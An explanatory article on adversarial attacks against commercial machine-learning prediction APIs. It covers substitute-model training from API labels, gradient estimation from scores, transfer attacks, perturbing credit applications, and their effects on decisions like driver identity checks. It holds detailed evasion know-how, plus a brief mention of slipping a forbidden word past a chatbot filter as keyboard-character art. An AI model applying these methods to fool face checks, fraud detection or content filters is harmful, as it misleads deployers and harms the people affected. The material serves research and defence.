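# Adversarial attacks on machine-learning APIs and their consequences for policy

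## What prediction APIs and adversarial examples are

A prediction API is a service that takes an input over the network, runs a machine-learning model on it and returns the output, while the model stays hidden on the provider's servers. (API stands for application programming interface, the part of a program that other programs can call.) Amazon, Google, Microsoft and smaller firms sell these services, which let a delivery company compare faces or a newspaper screen comments without training its own model. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong but a person still interprets it correctly. Researchers have made adversarial examples from photographs, recordings and text, and since 2016 they have tested them on models that companies offer through prediction APIs. The harm from a wrong answer depends on how the customer uses it.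 An error in an identity check can shut someone out of work, while a bad label in a holiday album does little harm.

### What the service returns

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes how companies sold access to prediction APIs in the early days. Customers paid for each query, meaning each input they sent to the API, and got back a label. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the smaller firm BigML also returned a confidence value, a precise number for the probability the model assigned to that label.

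Today's services return similar results in more varied forms. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs*, about Amazon's image-analysis service, give the example of a beach photograph that is labelled "Water" with a score of 99 and "Palm Tree" with a score of 35, on a scale from 0 to 100. The same service can also compare two faces and return a similarity score, or search a collection of stored faces and return a list of matches, most similar first. Services that run large general-purpose AI models return free text, such as a description of a photograph, often without a score, and the customer must find a way to turn that text into an action.

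AWS describes the confidence score as the probability that the prediction is correct. At best, this is true on average for the kinds of input the provider expected, and an attacker looks for inputs for which the score is misleading.

### From a score to a decision

A system turns a score into a decision by comparing it with a decision threshold, the score above which the system accepts, flags or matches an input. The provider supplies the score, and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system on people, usually picks the threshold. AWS recommends a threshold of 99% for face matches where accuracy is important, but leaves the choice to the customer.

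Uber's selfie check shows how an API's output can lead to a decision about a person. The ride and delivery company asks a driver for a selfie and uses Microsoft's Face API to compare it with a photograph it has already validated. The API returns a degree of match, which a threshold turns into a pass or a fail. Uber chose this API after testing several vendors across a range of thresholds and plotting the share of true matches each one accepted against the share of false ones. Uber decides what happens after a fail, and states on its page for UK drivers that it will immediately suspend the driver's account temporarily while it carries out further checks. Drivers can choose whether software or a human reviewer looks at the selfie.

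In 2021, Uber Eats removed Pa Edrissa Manjang, a courier in Oxfordshire, for "continued mismatches" in its face checks. The BBC's *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case* reports that he later received a payout, having alleged that the checks were racially discriminatory. It is less clear whether a person ever looked properly at his photographs. The UK's equality regulator, the EHRC, which helped to fund his case, describes a failed check and a "subsequent automated process", while Uber told the BBC that its check includes "robust human review". Nobody attacked the system, and the complaint concerned ordinary error, but a mismatch that someone had caused on purpose would have gone through the same steps, from score to threshold to suspension to lost work. In the United States, Uber now promises that trained agents will review an account flagged for fraud before the company acts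 on it, and that drivers can contest a deactivation.

Deployers consider more than accuracy when they choose thresholds. In September 2024, UK police chiefs learned that the face-search system for their national database suggested wrong matches more often for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the chiefs' council ordered a higher threshold, which reduced the bias significantly, but reversed the order a month later because forces complained of getting fewer "investigative leads". Specially trained operators run these searches, as the Home Office points out, so a match is a suggestion to a person. In Uber's UK check, by contrast, a mismatch suspends the account before further checks take place.

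Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, call an AI system high-risk when its purpose is to automate or influence a socially sensitive decision, such as one about housing, credit, employment or healthcare. European law has its own list of high-risk uses. Under either definition, the same API can be used in a harmless photo album or a high-risk system, and the provider may not know which.

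### The attacker's problem

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial example". They found that for every image they tried, on every network they studied, they could make a change that was hard to see and that made the network misclassify the image. The change made to the original input is the perturbation. Write x for the input, f(x) for the model's answer and δ for the perturbation. The attacker then wants to

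minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

where ‖δ‖ is some measure of the size of the change, and x + δ must still be a valid image, with no pixel darker than black or brighter than white. This is an untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong answer. A targeted attack aims at one chosen wrong answer t, so the condition becomes f(x + δ) = t. Szegedy and colleagues posed the targeted version, and got a well-known image classifier to label a whole column of unrelated pictures "ostrich". A targeted attack is at least as hard as an untargeted one, since any success at the former is also a success at the latter.

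Many experiments instead fix a perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), which is the largest change allowed, and look for the most damaging change within it. For images, the budget usually limits how much any single pixel value may change. The result is an attack success rate, which is the share of adversarial examples that produce the wrong answer the attacker wanted.

A success rate means little without the budget and the target, and it doesn't account for how many tries the attacker gets. Even an attack that works only one time in ten would get at least one of ten altered photographs through about 65% of the time, if the attempts were independent.

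### Why tiny changes can be enough

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the simplest explanation, using only multiplication, of why an invisible change to an input can alter a model's answer.

Take a small colour image, 32 pixels by 32, with three colour values per pixel: 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 1. Suppose the model multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score s, which it converts to a probability by the standard logistic formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Let every weight have size 0.02, some positive and some negative, and let the image start with a score of −1, a probability of 27%. Now move every pixel value by 8/255, which is 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. Move it up where the weight is positive and down where the weight is negative, so that every change pushes the score the same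 way:

3,072 × 0.02 × 8/255 ≈ 1.9

The score rises to about 0.9 and the probability to about 72%. If the decision threshold is 50%, the answer flips. The attacker changed the pixels more than necessary, since a shift of just over 4/255 per pixel would have reached the threshold.

Random changes of the same size have almost no effect. If each pixel moves up or down by 8/255 with equal chance, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift grows only with the square root of the number of pixels. Here it is about 0.03, which leaves the probability below 28%. The gap widens with larger images. If the weights stay the same size, four times as many pixels quadruple the attacker's shift but only double the shift from random noise. A model can therefore handle grainy photographs well and still fail against an adversary.

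Real linear models behave like this. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. Perturbations with a budget of 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%. They argued that neural networks fail for the same reason, because designers make them behave nearly linearly so that they are easier to train. A fast attack that treats the network as linear made one of their digit-reading networks misclassify 89.4% of the altered images. With random noise added during training, the error rate was still between 86% and 91%.

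The success of that attack does not prove the explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption directly by computing where a network's behaviour along a line stops being linear. The original image and its adversarial version lay in different linear regions, and the network's behaviour was less linear along the adversarial direction than along a random one, the opposite of what the theory requires. The arithmetic above shows that many tiny changes can add up, which explains the fragility of linear models, but the fragility of deep networks is harder to explain. Another possible explanation is that deep networks rely on features of images that people do not use.

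Goodfellow and colleagues also measured how sure the fooled network was. On the images it got wrong, its average confidence was 97.6%. That is awkward for a common safeguard. AWS lets customers send predictions to human reviewers, and a customer who does this by confidence threshold sends only the predictions that fall below it. A confident error would go straight past the reviewer, who might well have caught it, since a person still reads an adversarial example correctly. Customers can instead send a random sample for review, which would catch some confident errors, in proportion to the size of the sample. (The 97.6% comes from a 2014 digit reader, and commercial services may behave differently.)

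### Attacking a model one cannot see

In the worked example, the attacker knew the weights. A customer of a prediction API has only black-box access, which means the customer can send inputs and see outputs but not the model's parameters. This gives little protection to a model as simple as the one above. Tramèr and colleagues showed that each exact confidence value gives the attacker one equation, so 3,073 queries would reveal all 3,072 weights and the constant term. Those queries would cost about $1.54 at the minimum price Google set in 2016 for access to a customer's model, 50 cents per 1,000 queries.

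Commercial image and speech models are far larger, but an attacker does not need an exact copy. The attacker can work out the perturbation on a substitute model they control and rely on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. They can also query the hidden model repeatedly with slightly different inputs, using its answers to adjust the next input. Recent methods can do this with fewer than 1,000 queries in most cases, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to the field from the US standards institute NIST.

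Scores make the second route easier, because an attacker can use them to see whether a change helped even when the label stays the same. The route can still work without them. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) saw only labels when they built substitutes for models hosted by three companies, and the hosted models misclassified most of their adversarial examples.

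### What "imperceptible" means

An adversarial example can contain a visible change, as long as a person still reads the input correctly. People often call these changes imperceptible, and in photographs they can be. Goodfellow and colleagues changed a Google network's answer with a perturbation of about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. For handwritten digits, their budget of 0.25 let each pixel change by up to a quarter of the range from black to white, which is plainly visible. But each pixel in those images amounts to ink or no ink, and people read the altered digits without difficulty.

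Researchers use a number as a rough substitute for human judgment, because a person can't judge every step of a calculation that runs thousands of times. No viewer would notice a photograph shifted one pixel to the left, but the shift changes the values along every sharp edge by far more than 8/255. A change that is obvious to people can also affect a classifier less than a much smaller one. Szegedy and colleagues covered digits in random noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, and a classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth that size reduced accuracy to zero.

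For audio, the usual measure is how loud the added noise is relative to the original recording. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack on speech transcription in which the altered recording is very similar to the original, but the software transcribes it as any sentence the attacker chooses. Loudness is also only an approximate measure of whether a listener will notice the noise, since a hiss that is inaudible during speech is obvious in a pause.

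The smallest possible change to a text is a whole character, which a careful reader can usually notice. Adversarial text is therefore required to mean the same as the original rather than look the same. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a forbidden word drawn as a picture out of keyboard characters, which got past a chatbot that blocked the plain word. The change is easy to see, but a reader still understands the same word. The number of altered characters is a poor measure of whether the meaning has changed, because adding the three letters of "not" reverses a sentence, while a full paraphrase may preserve its meaning.

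### Attacker, victim, or someone hiding

Sometimes the person a decision is about submits the altered input. In the second half of 2020, the US identity-verification company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks by people who wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of someone else. Vassilev and colleagues report that these people were trying to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently. Most of the attempts were cruder than the mathematical methods above, and a human reviewer would have misread some of the inputs, but here too the person deceives the system to gain from its decision.

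In other cases the harm falls on someone who had no part in altering the input. Papernot and colleagues altered a picture of a stop sign so that a network read it as a yield sign. Such a sign would endanger people in the car and on the crossing. Vassilev and colleagues describe printed eyeglass frames that can make a face recognition system mistake the wearer for another person, who may then have to answer for what the wearer did.

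The same frames can also stop a system from recognising the wearer. The wearer may be a fugitive, or may only want to walk down a street without being logged, and a success rate for the frames does not show which. Musser and colleagues note that it is hard to separate a worrying attack from neutral or even expected behaviour, such as putting on sunglasses to make recognition harder.

Someone trying to avoid a match needs only an untargeted attack, because any score below the threshold will do, while impersonating a particular person requires a targeted attack. Raising the threshold therefore makes impersonation harder and avoiding a match easier. It also rejects more honest drivers whose selfies came out badly.

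## The 2016 attack on models hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google

In 2016, Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 images of handwritten digits to MetaMind, a company that trained neural networks for its customers and hosted them behind a prediction API. The resulting model labelled about 95% of test digits correctly. They then attacked it using only the labels it returned, without being told what kind of network it was. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) extended the attack to models hosted by Amazon and Google.

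All three models were trained on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 greyscale images of digits. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, represented by 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white).

### Training a substitute on the API's labels

The attack needs a substitute model whose answers change at roughly the same points as the hidden model's. Training one from scratch would normally take tens of thousands of labelled images. Papernot and colleagues started with 150 and produced the rest by repeating four steps:

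1. Send each new image to the API and record the label.
2. Train the substitute on all the images and labels so far.
3. Make a new image from each existing one by shifting its pixels in a direction computed from the substitute.
4. Add the new images to the set and start again.

The direction in step 3 comes from the substitute's Jacobian, which is a table of sensitivities. It has a row for each of the ten digits and a column for each of the 784 pixels. Each entry gives the rate at which the substitute's score for that digit changes as that pixel gets brighter. Suppose the API labels an image "7". The attacker takes the row for 7 and keeps only the signs: +1 where brightening the pixel raises the score for 7, and −1 where it lowers the score. Every pixel then moves by a fixed step in the direction of its sign:

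S_{ρ+1} = { x + λ · sgn(J_F(x)[Õ(x)]) : x ∈ S_ρ } ∪ S_ρ

Here S_ρ is the set of images after ρ rounds, F is the substitute, J_F(x) is its Jacobian at the image x, and Õ(x) is the label the API returned for x, which selects the row of the Jacobian. The step λ was 0.1, a tenth of the range from black to white. The union ∪ keeps the old images in the set.

The new images lie where the substitute's score is changing, which is where the substitute most needs correct labels. When Papernot and colleagues instead chose new images by adding random noise, the substitutes failed to learn.

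Each round doubles the set, and each image requires one query. A starting set of 100 images grows to 800 after three rounds, 6,400 after six and 102,400 after ten. The researchers slowed this growth from the fourth round on by making new images from only 400 randomly chosen ones per round, so six rounds required 800 + 3 × 400 = 2,000 queries. They also reversed the sign of λ every few rounds, which made the substitute a closer match, perhaps because repeated steps in one direction push pixels past black or white, where the software has to cut them off.

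The substitutes were poor at classifying digits. The one for MetaMind reached 81% accuracy after six rounds, and another, which started from 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad, reached 67%. A substitute can be inaccurate and still useful, because its classifications only have to change where the target's do. In a separate test with traffic signs, the least accurate of three substitutes produced adversarial examples that transferred at least as well as the others'.

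### Results

Finally, Papernot and colleagues used the fast attack by Goodfellow and colleagues, which moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction increases the substitute's error. They altered all 10,000 MNIST test images with ε = 0.3 and sent them to the hosted models. MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of them, or 78.72% when the substitute's training had started from the trackpad digits.

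They tried two kinds of substitute against Amazon and Google, a neural network and a logistic regression. A logistic regression is a weighted sum like the one in the worked example above, extended to ten classes. Using a logistic regression and 800 queries, they got Amazon's model to misclassify 96.19% of their adversarial examples and Google's to misclassify 88.94%. The table gives the rates for all the combinations they tried.

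| Queries | Amazon, network substitute | Amazon, logistic substitute | Google, network substitute | Google, logistic substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000 (with both refinements) | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

At Google's minimum price at the time, 800 queries would have cost 40 cents. Amazon's service also returned probabilities, which the researchers discarded to show that labels were enough for the attack.

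The rates include some errors that the attack did not cause, since MetaMind's model misclassified about 5% of unaltered digits, and Amazon's and Google's about 8%. The size of the perturbation is a more serious limitation. At ε = 0.3 it is plainly visible, although the digit stays readable, and smaller perturbations can be much less effective. In one test on a model the researchers had trained themselves, 85% of adversarial examples transferred at ε = 0.5, but only 22% at ε = 0.25.

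The attacker also had little control over which wrong label the model returned. As ε grew, MetaMind's model labelled more of the altered digits as 4 or 8, regardless of the original digit.

### Why the examples transfer

A model's gradient lists the rate at which its error would change as each pixel is brightened. The fast attack uses only the signs of these rates, which show whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower the error. If two models had the same sign at every pixel, the attack would produce the same perturbation for both.

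Papernot and colleagues tested whether the signs in the substitute and the target agree more often than chance would predict. For each pixel, they measured how often the sign was positive in the substitute, in the target, and in both. If the models were unrelated, the share positive in both would be the product of the other two shares, so two signs that are each positive half the time would both be positive a quarter of the time. The researchers added up the departures from this rule into a chi-square score. Their substitutes scored between 61,403 and 88,813, while a pair of random sign tables scored 596. The agreement was strongest in the middle of the image, where the digit is, and increased as the substitute was trained.

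This is good evidence that the gradients are correlated, though the target was a model on the researchers' own computer, since they couldn't read the gradients of a hosted one. It is weaker evidence that the correlation explains transfer. The substitute with the lowest score had the highest transfer rate (76%), and the one with the highest score had a rate of 61%. Papernot and colleagues do report that substitutes with lower transfer rates matched the target's gradient signs on fewer pixels, which fits their explanation better than the scores do. They call the explanation an intuition and leave a formal treatment to later work.

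It also leaves open why two separately trained models should have similar gradients. A survey, *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), cites a later explanation from Ilyas and colleagues, who trace the weakness to the training data. They argue that the images contain faint patterns that help predict the label but that a small change can reverse. Any model that learns the task well is likely to pick up some of the same patterns, so a perturbation that disrupts them will affect many models.

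That would explain transfer between very different kinds of model, which *Transferability in Machine Learning* measured on digits. A support vector machine (which separates classes with a boundary as far as possible from both) misclassified 91% of the adversarial examples made for a logistic regression, and a decision tree (a sequence of yes-or-no questions) misclassified 87%. Neural networks were the most resistant, misclassifying at most 38% of the examples made for other kinds of model. A vote among five different models still misclassified up to 44%. An attacker can therefore have a good chance of success without knowing what kind of model a company uses.

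Targeted attacks, which aim for one chosen wrong label, are harder to transfer. According to the same survey, their adversarial examples rarely produce that label on another model. This difficulty does not arise when a model has only two possible answers, such as approve and decline, because the only wrong answer is then the one the attacker wants.

### Defences that only hide the gradient

An obvious defence against attacks that follow the gradient is to make the gradient useless, which Papernot and colleagues call gradient masking. The defender trains the model so that its output barely changes around each training image, and an attacker who computes the gradient there gets no useful direction. But the decision boundary may still be close by, and the attacker can find it using a substitute model that lacks the defence.

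Defensive distillation, a training method of this kind, protected a digit model against the fast attack when the researchers computed the attack on the model itself. Adversarial examples computed on an ordinary substitute model still caused errors at every setting they tried.

Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, had more mixed results. A model trained against perturbations of ε = 0.15 misclassified 10% of adversarial examples made with its own gradient at ε = 0.3, and 39% of those made with a substitute model. The attack that needed less access worked better, which suggests that the training had partly hidden the gradient rather than moved the decision boundary. Training at ε = 0.3 reduced these rates to 0.9% and 1.3%, but it protected the model only against perturbations up to that size. At ε = 0.4, the attack using the model's own gradient succeeded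 30% of the time.

Papernot and colleagues also tried to protect a model hosted by Google. The service did not let customers generate new adversarial examples at every step of training, so the researchers periodically added large batches. The resulting model misclassified 8.75% of ordinary digits and, after six rounds of substitute training, 100% of the adversarial ones.

### Whose models these were

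Papernot and colleagues had supplied the training data for all three models and held the models in their own accounts, so no customer relied on the answers and nobody's job, loan or benefits depended on them. They disclosed the attacks to MetaMind, Amazon and Google, and noted that the attacks had therefore caused no damage. Tramèr and colleagues, who copied models on Amazon and BigML, also worked in their own accounts and told the companies in February 2016.

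The researchers still did not know how the companies had chosen and trained the models. They later concluded from Amazon's documentation that its model was a logistic regression, and they never found out what Google used. They did know what task the models performed and what the inputs looked like, and in most tests their starting images came from the same collection as the training data. The results with the trackpad digits suggest that this last advantage was modest.

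In *Active Deep Learning Attacks under Strict Rate Limitations for Online API Calls*, Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues (2018) trained substitutes for a model that the provider had built from its own data. The service, DatumBox, labelled text as subjective or objective and allowed 1,000 free calls a day. A substitute trained on 5,000 labelled tweets and tested on another 5,000 disagreed with the service about 13% of the time. One trained on only 100 tweets disagreed about a third of the time. Adding some 1,000 tweets that the substitute was unsure about cut this to 19%, while adding the same number of random tweets left it at 31%. The test set for these last three figures had only 100 tweets. A daily limit therefore slows an attacker, but 800 queries fit within one day's allowance, and Papernot and colleagues point out that a group could split the queries among several accounts.

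### Credit scores and "imperceptible" changes to a form

Amazon's model used logistic regression. Lenders have traditionally scored applicants with this method and similar scorecards, as Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*. In the digit experiments, logistic regression was the most vulnerable kind of model. An adversarial example made for one logistic regression model fooled another, trained on different images, more than 94% of the time.

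The result does not carry over directly to loans. An attacker can change any of 784 pixels in an image of a digit, while a loan application may have 20 or 30 fields, so each change has to affect the model's output more. Changes to a form are also easier to notice. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) shows the same attack on a photograph of a koala, where the change is invisible, and on a medical record, where anyone comparing the two versions can see which numbers have changed.

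A loan officer, however, sees only the altered version. Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, therefore define an imperceptible change by how likely an expert is to check the field. They measure it as

d(r) = ‖r ⊙ v‖

where r lists the changes to each field, v lists how important each field is to the expert, and ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. A false salary counts heavily, and a false number of pets hardly counts at all. The attack looks for fields that matter to the model but not to the expert.

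This is close to the original idea of an adversarial example. An applicant who doubles their income on the form commits ordinary fraud, which misleads a human reader as well as the model. If the score depends on the number of pets, changing that number can mislead the model, but a sensible reader would still reach the right decision.

Ballet and colleagues tested their attack on neural networks trained on four public credit datasets. It changed the decision on 86% to 97% of applications. On a dataset of credit-card customers, the average change, weighted by importance, was only 6% of the distance to the most similar other customer. On an Australian dataset, the average change was about four times the distance to the most similar other applicant, so the altered application looked less like the original than some other applicant's did. The attack needed full access to the model, and the researchers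 used the correlation between each field and the outcome in place of a real expert's judgment. They also treated whole-number fields as continuous, so an altered form could contain a fraction where only a whole number makes sense.

Impossible forms are a common problem in this research. He and colleagues list seven properties that an imperceptible change to a table should have. The change should be small, alter few fields, keep the record typical of the data and avoid fields that normally vary little. It should also not change fixed facts such as age, use only possible values and keep related fields consistent. With the fast attack, they made a logistic regression misclassify 81% of applications in a German credit dataset, changing about four of the 20 fields on average. The model's normal accuracy was also about 81%, as would be expected if the attack reversed nearly every answer, including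 those that had been wrong.

The fields in a record must be consistent with each other, which rules out many attacks. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) identifies ten relationships that must hold within each record from Lending Club, a US lending platform. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) found that up to 82% of the examples from a standard attack broke the data's rules in tests on network intrusion and phishing data. In one of these domains, correcting the examples to obey the rules restored 34% of the model's accuracy. *FraudBench* (2026) therefore treats unrestricted attacks on financial records as a stress test, not a full estimate of how easily a model can be fooled.

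Niewzwaag and colleagues ran a more realistic test on nearly 400,000 Lending Club loans. They changed only what an applicant could plausibly alter: income, existing debts, the purpose of the loan and the postcode. Before the attack, a logistic regression flagged 76% of the loans that later went unpaid. The fast attack reduced this to 65%, and an attack that searches for the smallest change needed to cross the decision threshold reduced it to 56%. A transformer, a more complex kind of neural network, was more vulnerable to the second attack, which reduced its rate from 76% to 51%.

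The fast attack could change each numerical field by a tenth of its range. A quarter of the borrowers reported incomes above $90,000, so the attack could change a reported income by at least $9,000. A reader might find the new figure plausible, but anyone who compared it with a payslip would see that it was false. The researchers acknowledge that their attacks leave out the checks that lenders make.

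The lender bears the direct cost when such an attack succeeds. Random errors in the data hurt applicants too. When Niewzwaag and colleagues corrupted some fields at random, the logistic regression passed 81% of good borrowers, down from 84%.

The researchers ran all of these credit attacks on models they controlled. In *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains*, Sethi and Kantardzic (2017) attacked tabular models hosted by Google that detected spam, network intrusion and bots. With 1,000 trial queries, they produced records that the models accepted as legitimate at least 97% of the time. But they generated these records from scratch instead of making small changes to real ones, and they tested their credit dataset only on local models.

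A plausible next step is for an attacker to copy a hosted credit model and use the copy to find small changes to an application that would alter the model's decision. Tramèr and colleagues used 1,150 queries to make an exact copy of a decision tree that they had trained on German credit data and hosted on BigML. A real applicant would find it harder to get that many answers, because the lender is the API's customer and the applicant can query the model only by submitting an application in their own name. A loan broker who submits forms for hundreds of clients and sees which ones succeed would be in a better position.

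## Attacks on Google Cloud Vision and other image-labelling services

Google's Cloud Vision API labels photographs using a model that Google trained on its own images. Papernot and colleagues had attacked a different Google service, which hosted a model built from data they had uploaded. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues attacked Cloud Vision without knowing what data or design Google had used, and made it label a photograph of skiers "dog".

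Others had already fooled commercial models. Liu, Chen and others had used substitute models to attack Clarifai's image-labelling service, though Ilyas and colleagues point out that only 18% of the targeted adversarial examples in that attack transferred. In April 2017 another group made Cloud Vision mislabel images by adding random noise, a method that does not let the attacker choose the wrong label.

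Making Cloud Vision give a particular wrong label was hard because the service revealed so little. It had several thousand possible labels, but Google published no list of them. It returned at most ten for each picture, with scores that did not behave like probabilities. An attacker who wants a photograph of skiers labelled "dog" needs to know whether a small change has made "dog" more likely. But the labels returned for the photograph do not include "dog", so the attacker has no score for it.

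### Estimating the gradient from scores

Suppose for now that the attacker can see the score for "dog". Computing the exact gradient of that score requires the model's parameters, but the attacker could estimate it by taking each pixel value in turn, brightening it slightly, then darkening it, and comparing the two scores. A 299 by 299 pixel colour image has 268,203 values, so estimating a single gradient would take 536,406 queries.

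Ilyas and colleagues changed all the pixels at once, in random directions. They borrowed an existing method called natural evolution strategies (NES), which estimates the gradient as

ĝ = (1/n) · Σᵢ [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)] / (2σ) · uᵢ

Here F is the score for the target label and x is the current image. Each uᵢ is a list of random numbers, one per pixel value, and n is the number of lists. Each list produces two altered copies of x, one shifted along uᵢ and one in the opposite direction. The constant σ sets the size of the shift.

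For example, suppose an image has only two pixels and σ is 0.1. In the first pair of copies, the attacker brightens both pixels and gets a score of 0.42, then darkens both and gets 0.38. The slope is (0.42 − 0.38)/0.2 = 0.2, which the method assigns to both pixels. In the second pair, the attacker brightens the first pixel and darkens the second, which scores 0.44, then does the reverse, which scores 0.36. That slope is 0.4, which counts as +0.4 for the first pixel and −0.4 for the second. The averages are 0.3 for the first pixel and −0.1 for the second, so the attacker should brighten the first and darken the second.

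These two directions give the exact answer if the score changes linearly, but random directions are right only on average. Ilyas and colleagues used just 50 altered copies per estimate for images with over a quarter of a million values, so each estimate is very rough. The attack works despite this because it takes many small steps, uses only the sign of the estimate at each pixel, and keeps every pixel within the perturbation budget.

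### Starting from a picture of a dog

To get around the missing score, the researchers started with a photograph of a dog, which Cloud Vision labels "dog", and gradually changed it to resemble the skiing photograph. The attack alternates between moving every pixel closer to its value in the skiing photograph, as far as it can while "dog" stays in the returned list, and using the NES estimate to raise the score for "dog" so that the pixels can move further. If a step would push "dog" off the list, the attack tries a smaller one, and if that fails it backs up and approaches more slowly. It finishes when the image is within the budget of the skiing photograph and "dog" is the top label.

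A third version works without any scores. It adds random noise to the image many times and measures how high the target label ranks on average. An image that keeps its label under noise is probably further from the decision boundary, so this average can replace the score, but it requires many more queries.

Ilyas and colleagues measured success rates on a public 1,000-label network that they ran themselves. They chose the target labels at random and set ε at 0.05, about 13 of the 255 brightness steps. The last column of the table uses a price of $1.50 per 1,000 queries, which Li, Ji and colleagues (2019) list for Google's image services in *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors*.

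| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 | $17 |
| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | $74 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | $4,050 |

Some images took far more queries than the median. *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, gives a mean of 24,780 queries for the attack with access to all the scores, about twice the median.

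There is much less evidence from Cloud Vision itself. For the skiers, the researchers doubled the budget to ε = 0.1. The service returned "dog" with a score of 91% and "dog like mammal" with 87%, followed by "snow", "arctic" and "winter". The attack put a false label at the top without removing all the true ones. The earlier version also describes an untargeted attack on a photograph of a rifle, which lowered the highest score among labels similar to "gun". These are single images, and the researchers give no query count for either. The two examples show that the attack can work on Cloud Vision, but not how often. In LabSix's *Partial Information Attacks on Real-world AI* (2017), a short summary for general readers, the same team offered the images for download so that anyone could try them on Google's demonstration page.

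### Random noise and other simple changes

An attacker who only wants to remove the correct label can do it with much less effort. In *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017) added salt-and-pepper noise, which makes randomly chosen pixel values fully dark or fully bright. They started with 5% of the values and added another 5% at a time until none of Cloud Vision's labels was relevant to the picture. A teapot became "biology" and an aeroplane became "bird". Across 100 photographs, this took 14.25% noise on average, or about three noisy copies per picture, and never more than 35%. Noise also stopped the service from detecting faces, at an average of 23.8%, and from reading text that a person could still read.

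The noise is easy to see in the altered pictures. Hosseini and colleagues found that when they smoothed these pictures with a noise filter before sending them, Cloud Vision returned mostly the original labels.

Goodman and Wei (2019), in *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations*, tested noise, rotation and the removal of colour against image classifiers from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai. They report success rates near 100% on every service except Amazon's, where the rate was about 50%. They suspected that Amazon cleaned up images before labelling them. Blending a cat photograph with a busy background also worked nearly every time when the cat made up only 10% to 20% of the mixture, though an image with so little of the cat may no longer count as a cat picture.

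### Transfer with two queries

Goodman (2020), in *Transferability of Adversarial Examples to Attack Cloud-based Image Classifier Service*, used a substitute model to attack the same four companies' services. Goodman reasoned that many commercial services are probably built on the same few public networks, and therefore took one of those networks, retrained only its last layer, and looked for perturbations that disrupted its internal features as well as its final output. Goodman reports a success rate of over 90% across the four services with two queries per image, whereas Ilyas and colleagues used tens of thousands.

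That figure probably overstates the attack's effect. The test used 100 photographs of cats and counted any top label other than "cat" as a success. Microsoft's service got only 58 of the unaltered photographs right, so up to 42 points of its failure rate may have nothing to do with the attack. Judging a service by its top label alone is also harsh. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) shows a photograph of a baseball that Amazon's service labelled "sports" first, "sphere" second and "baseball" third. All three labels are correct, but a test that accepted only "baseball" as the top label would record an error.

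Mao and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 36,000 adversarial examples for each of two tasks, recognising objects and classifying gender. They generated the examples in 180 ways and sent them to Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. On average, the examples transferred poorly. Some choices gave consistent results, especially the fast one-step attack on object labels, but no substitute model design worked best in every case. Goodman's 90% should therefore be read as the result of a well-chosen attack on images of cats rather than the rate an attacker should expect.

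Transfer attacks need almost no queries, but the attacker can't predict which examples will work. Gradient estimation is more reliable and lets the attacker choose the label, though in 2018 it required sending a provider thousands of nearly identical pictures. Adding noise takes no skill, but anyone who looks at the resulting picture will see that something is wrong with it.

### Later tests of the same services

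These experiments date from roughly 2017 to 2021, and providers keep changing their models. *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images* (2019) notes that Cloud Vision had already become more robust to altered inputs but could still mislabel rotated images. *Requirements of API Documentation* (2020) reports that providers do not adequately tell developers how these services change, so a customer's own test can go out of date without warning.

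The newer attacks suggest the weakness remains. *StyLess* (2023) used a single substitute model to change Cloud Vision's top label on 85.2% of 1,000 photographs, although some of those changes may have been from one correct label to another. *S⁴ST* (2024) avoids that doubt because it aimed for chosen labels. The target or an equivalent term appeared among the labels from Google, Microsoft and Baidu 69.6% of the time on average with one substitute model, and 91.7% with several. The researchers also checked the unaltered pictures on Baidu, and neither the target nor an equivalent term ever appeared. These success rates are much higher than the 18% that targeted transfer earlier achieved on Clarifai.

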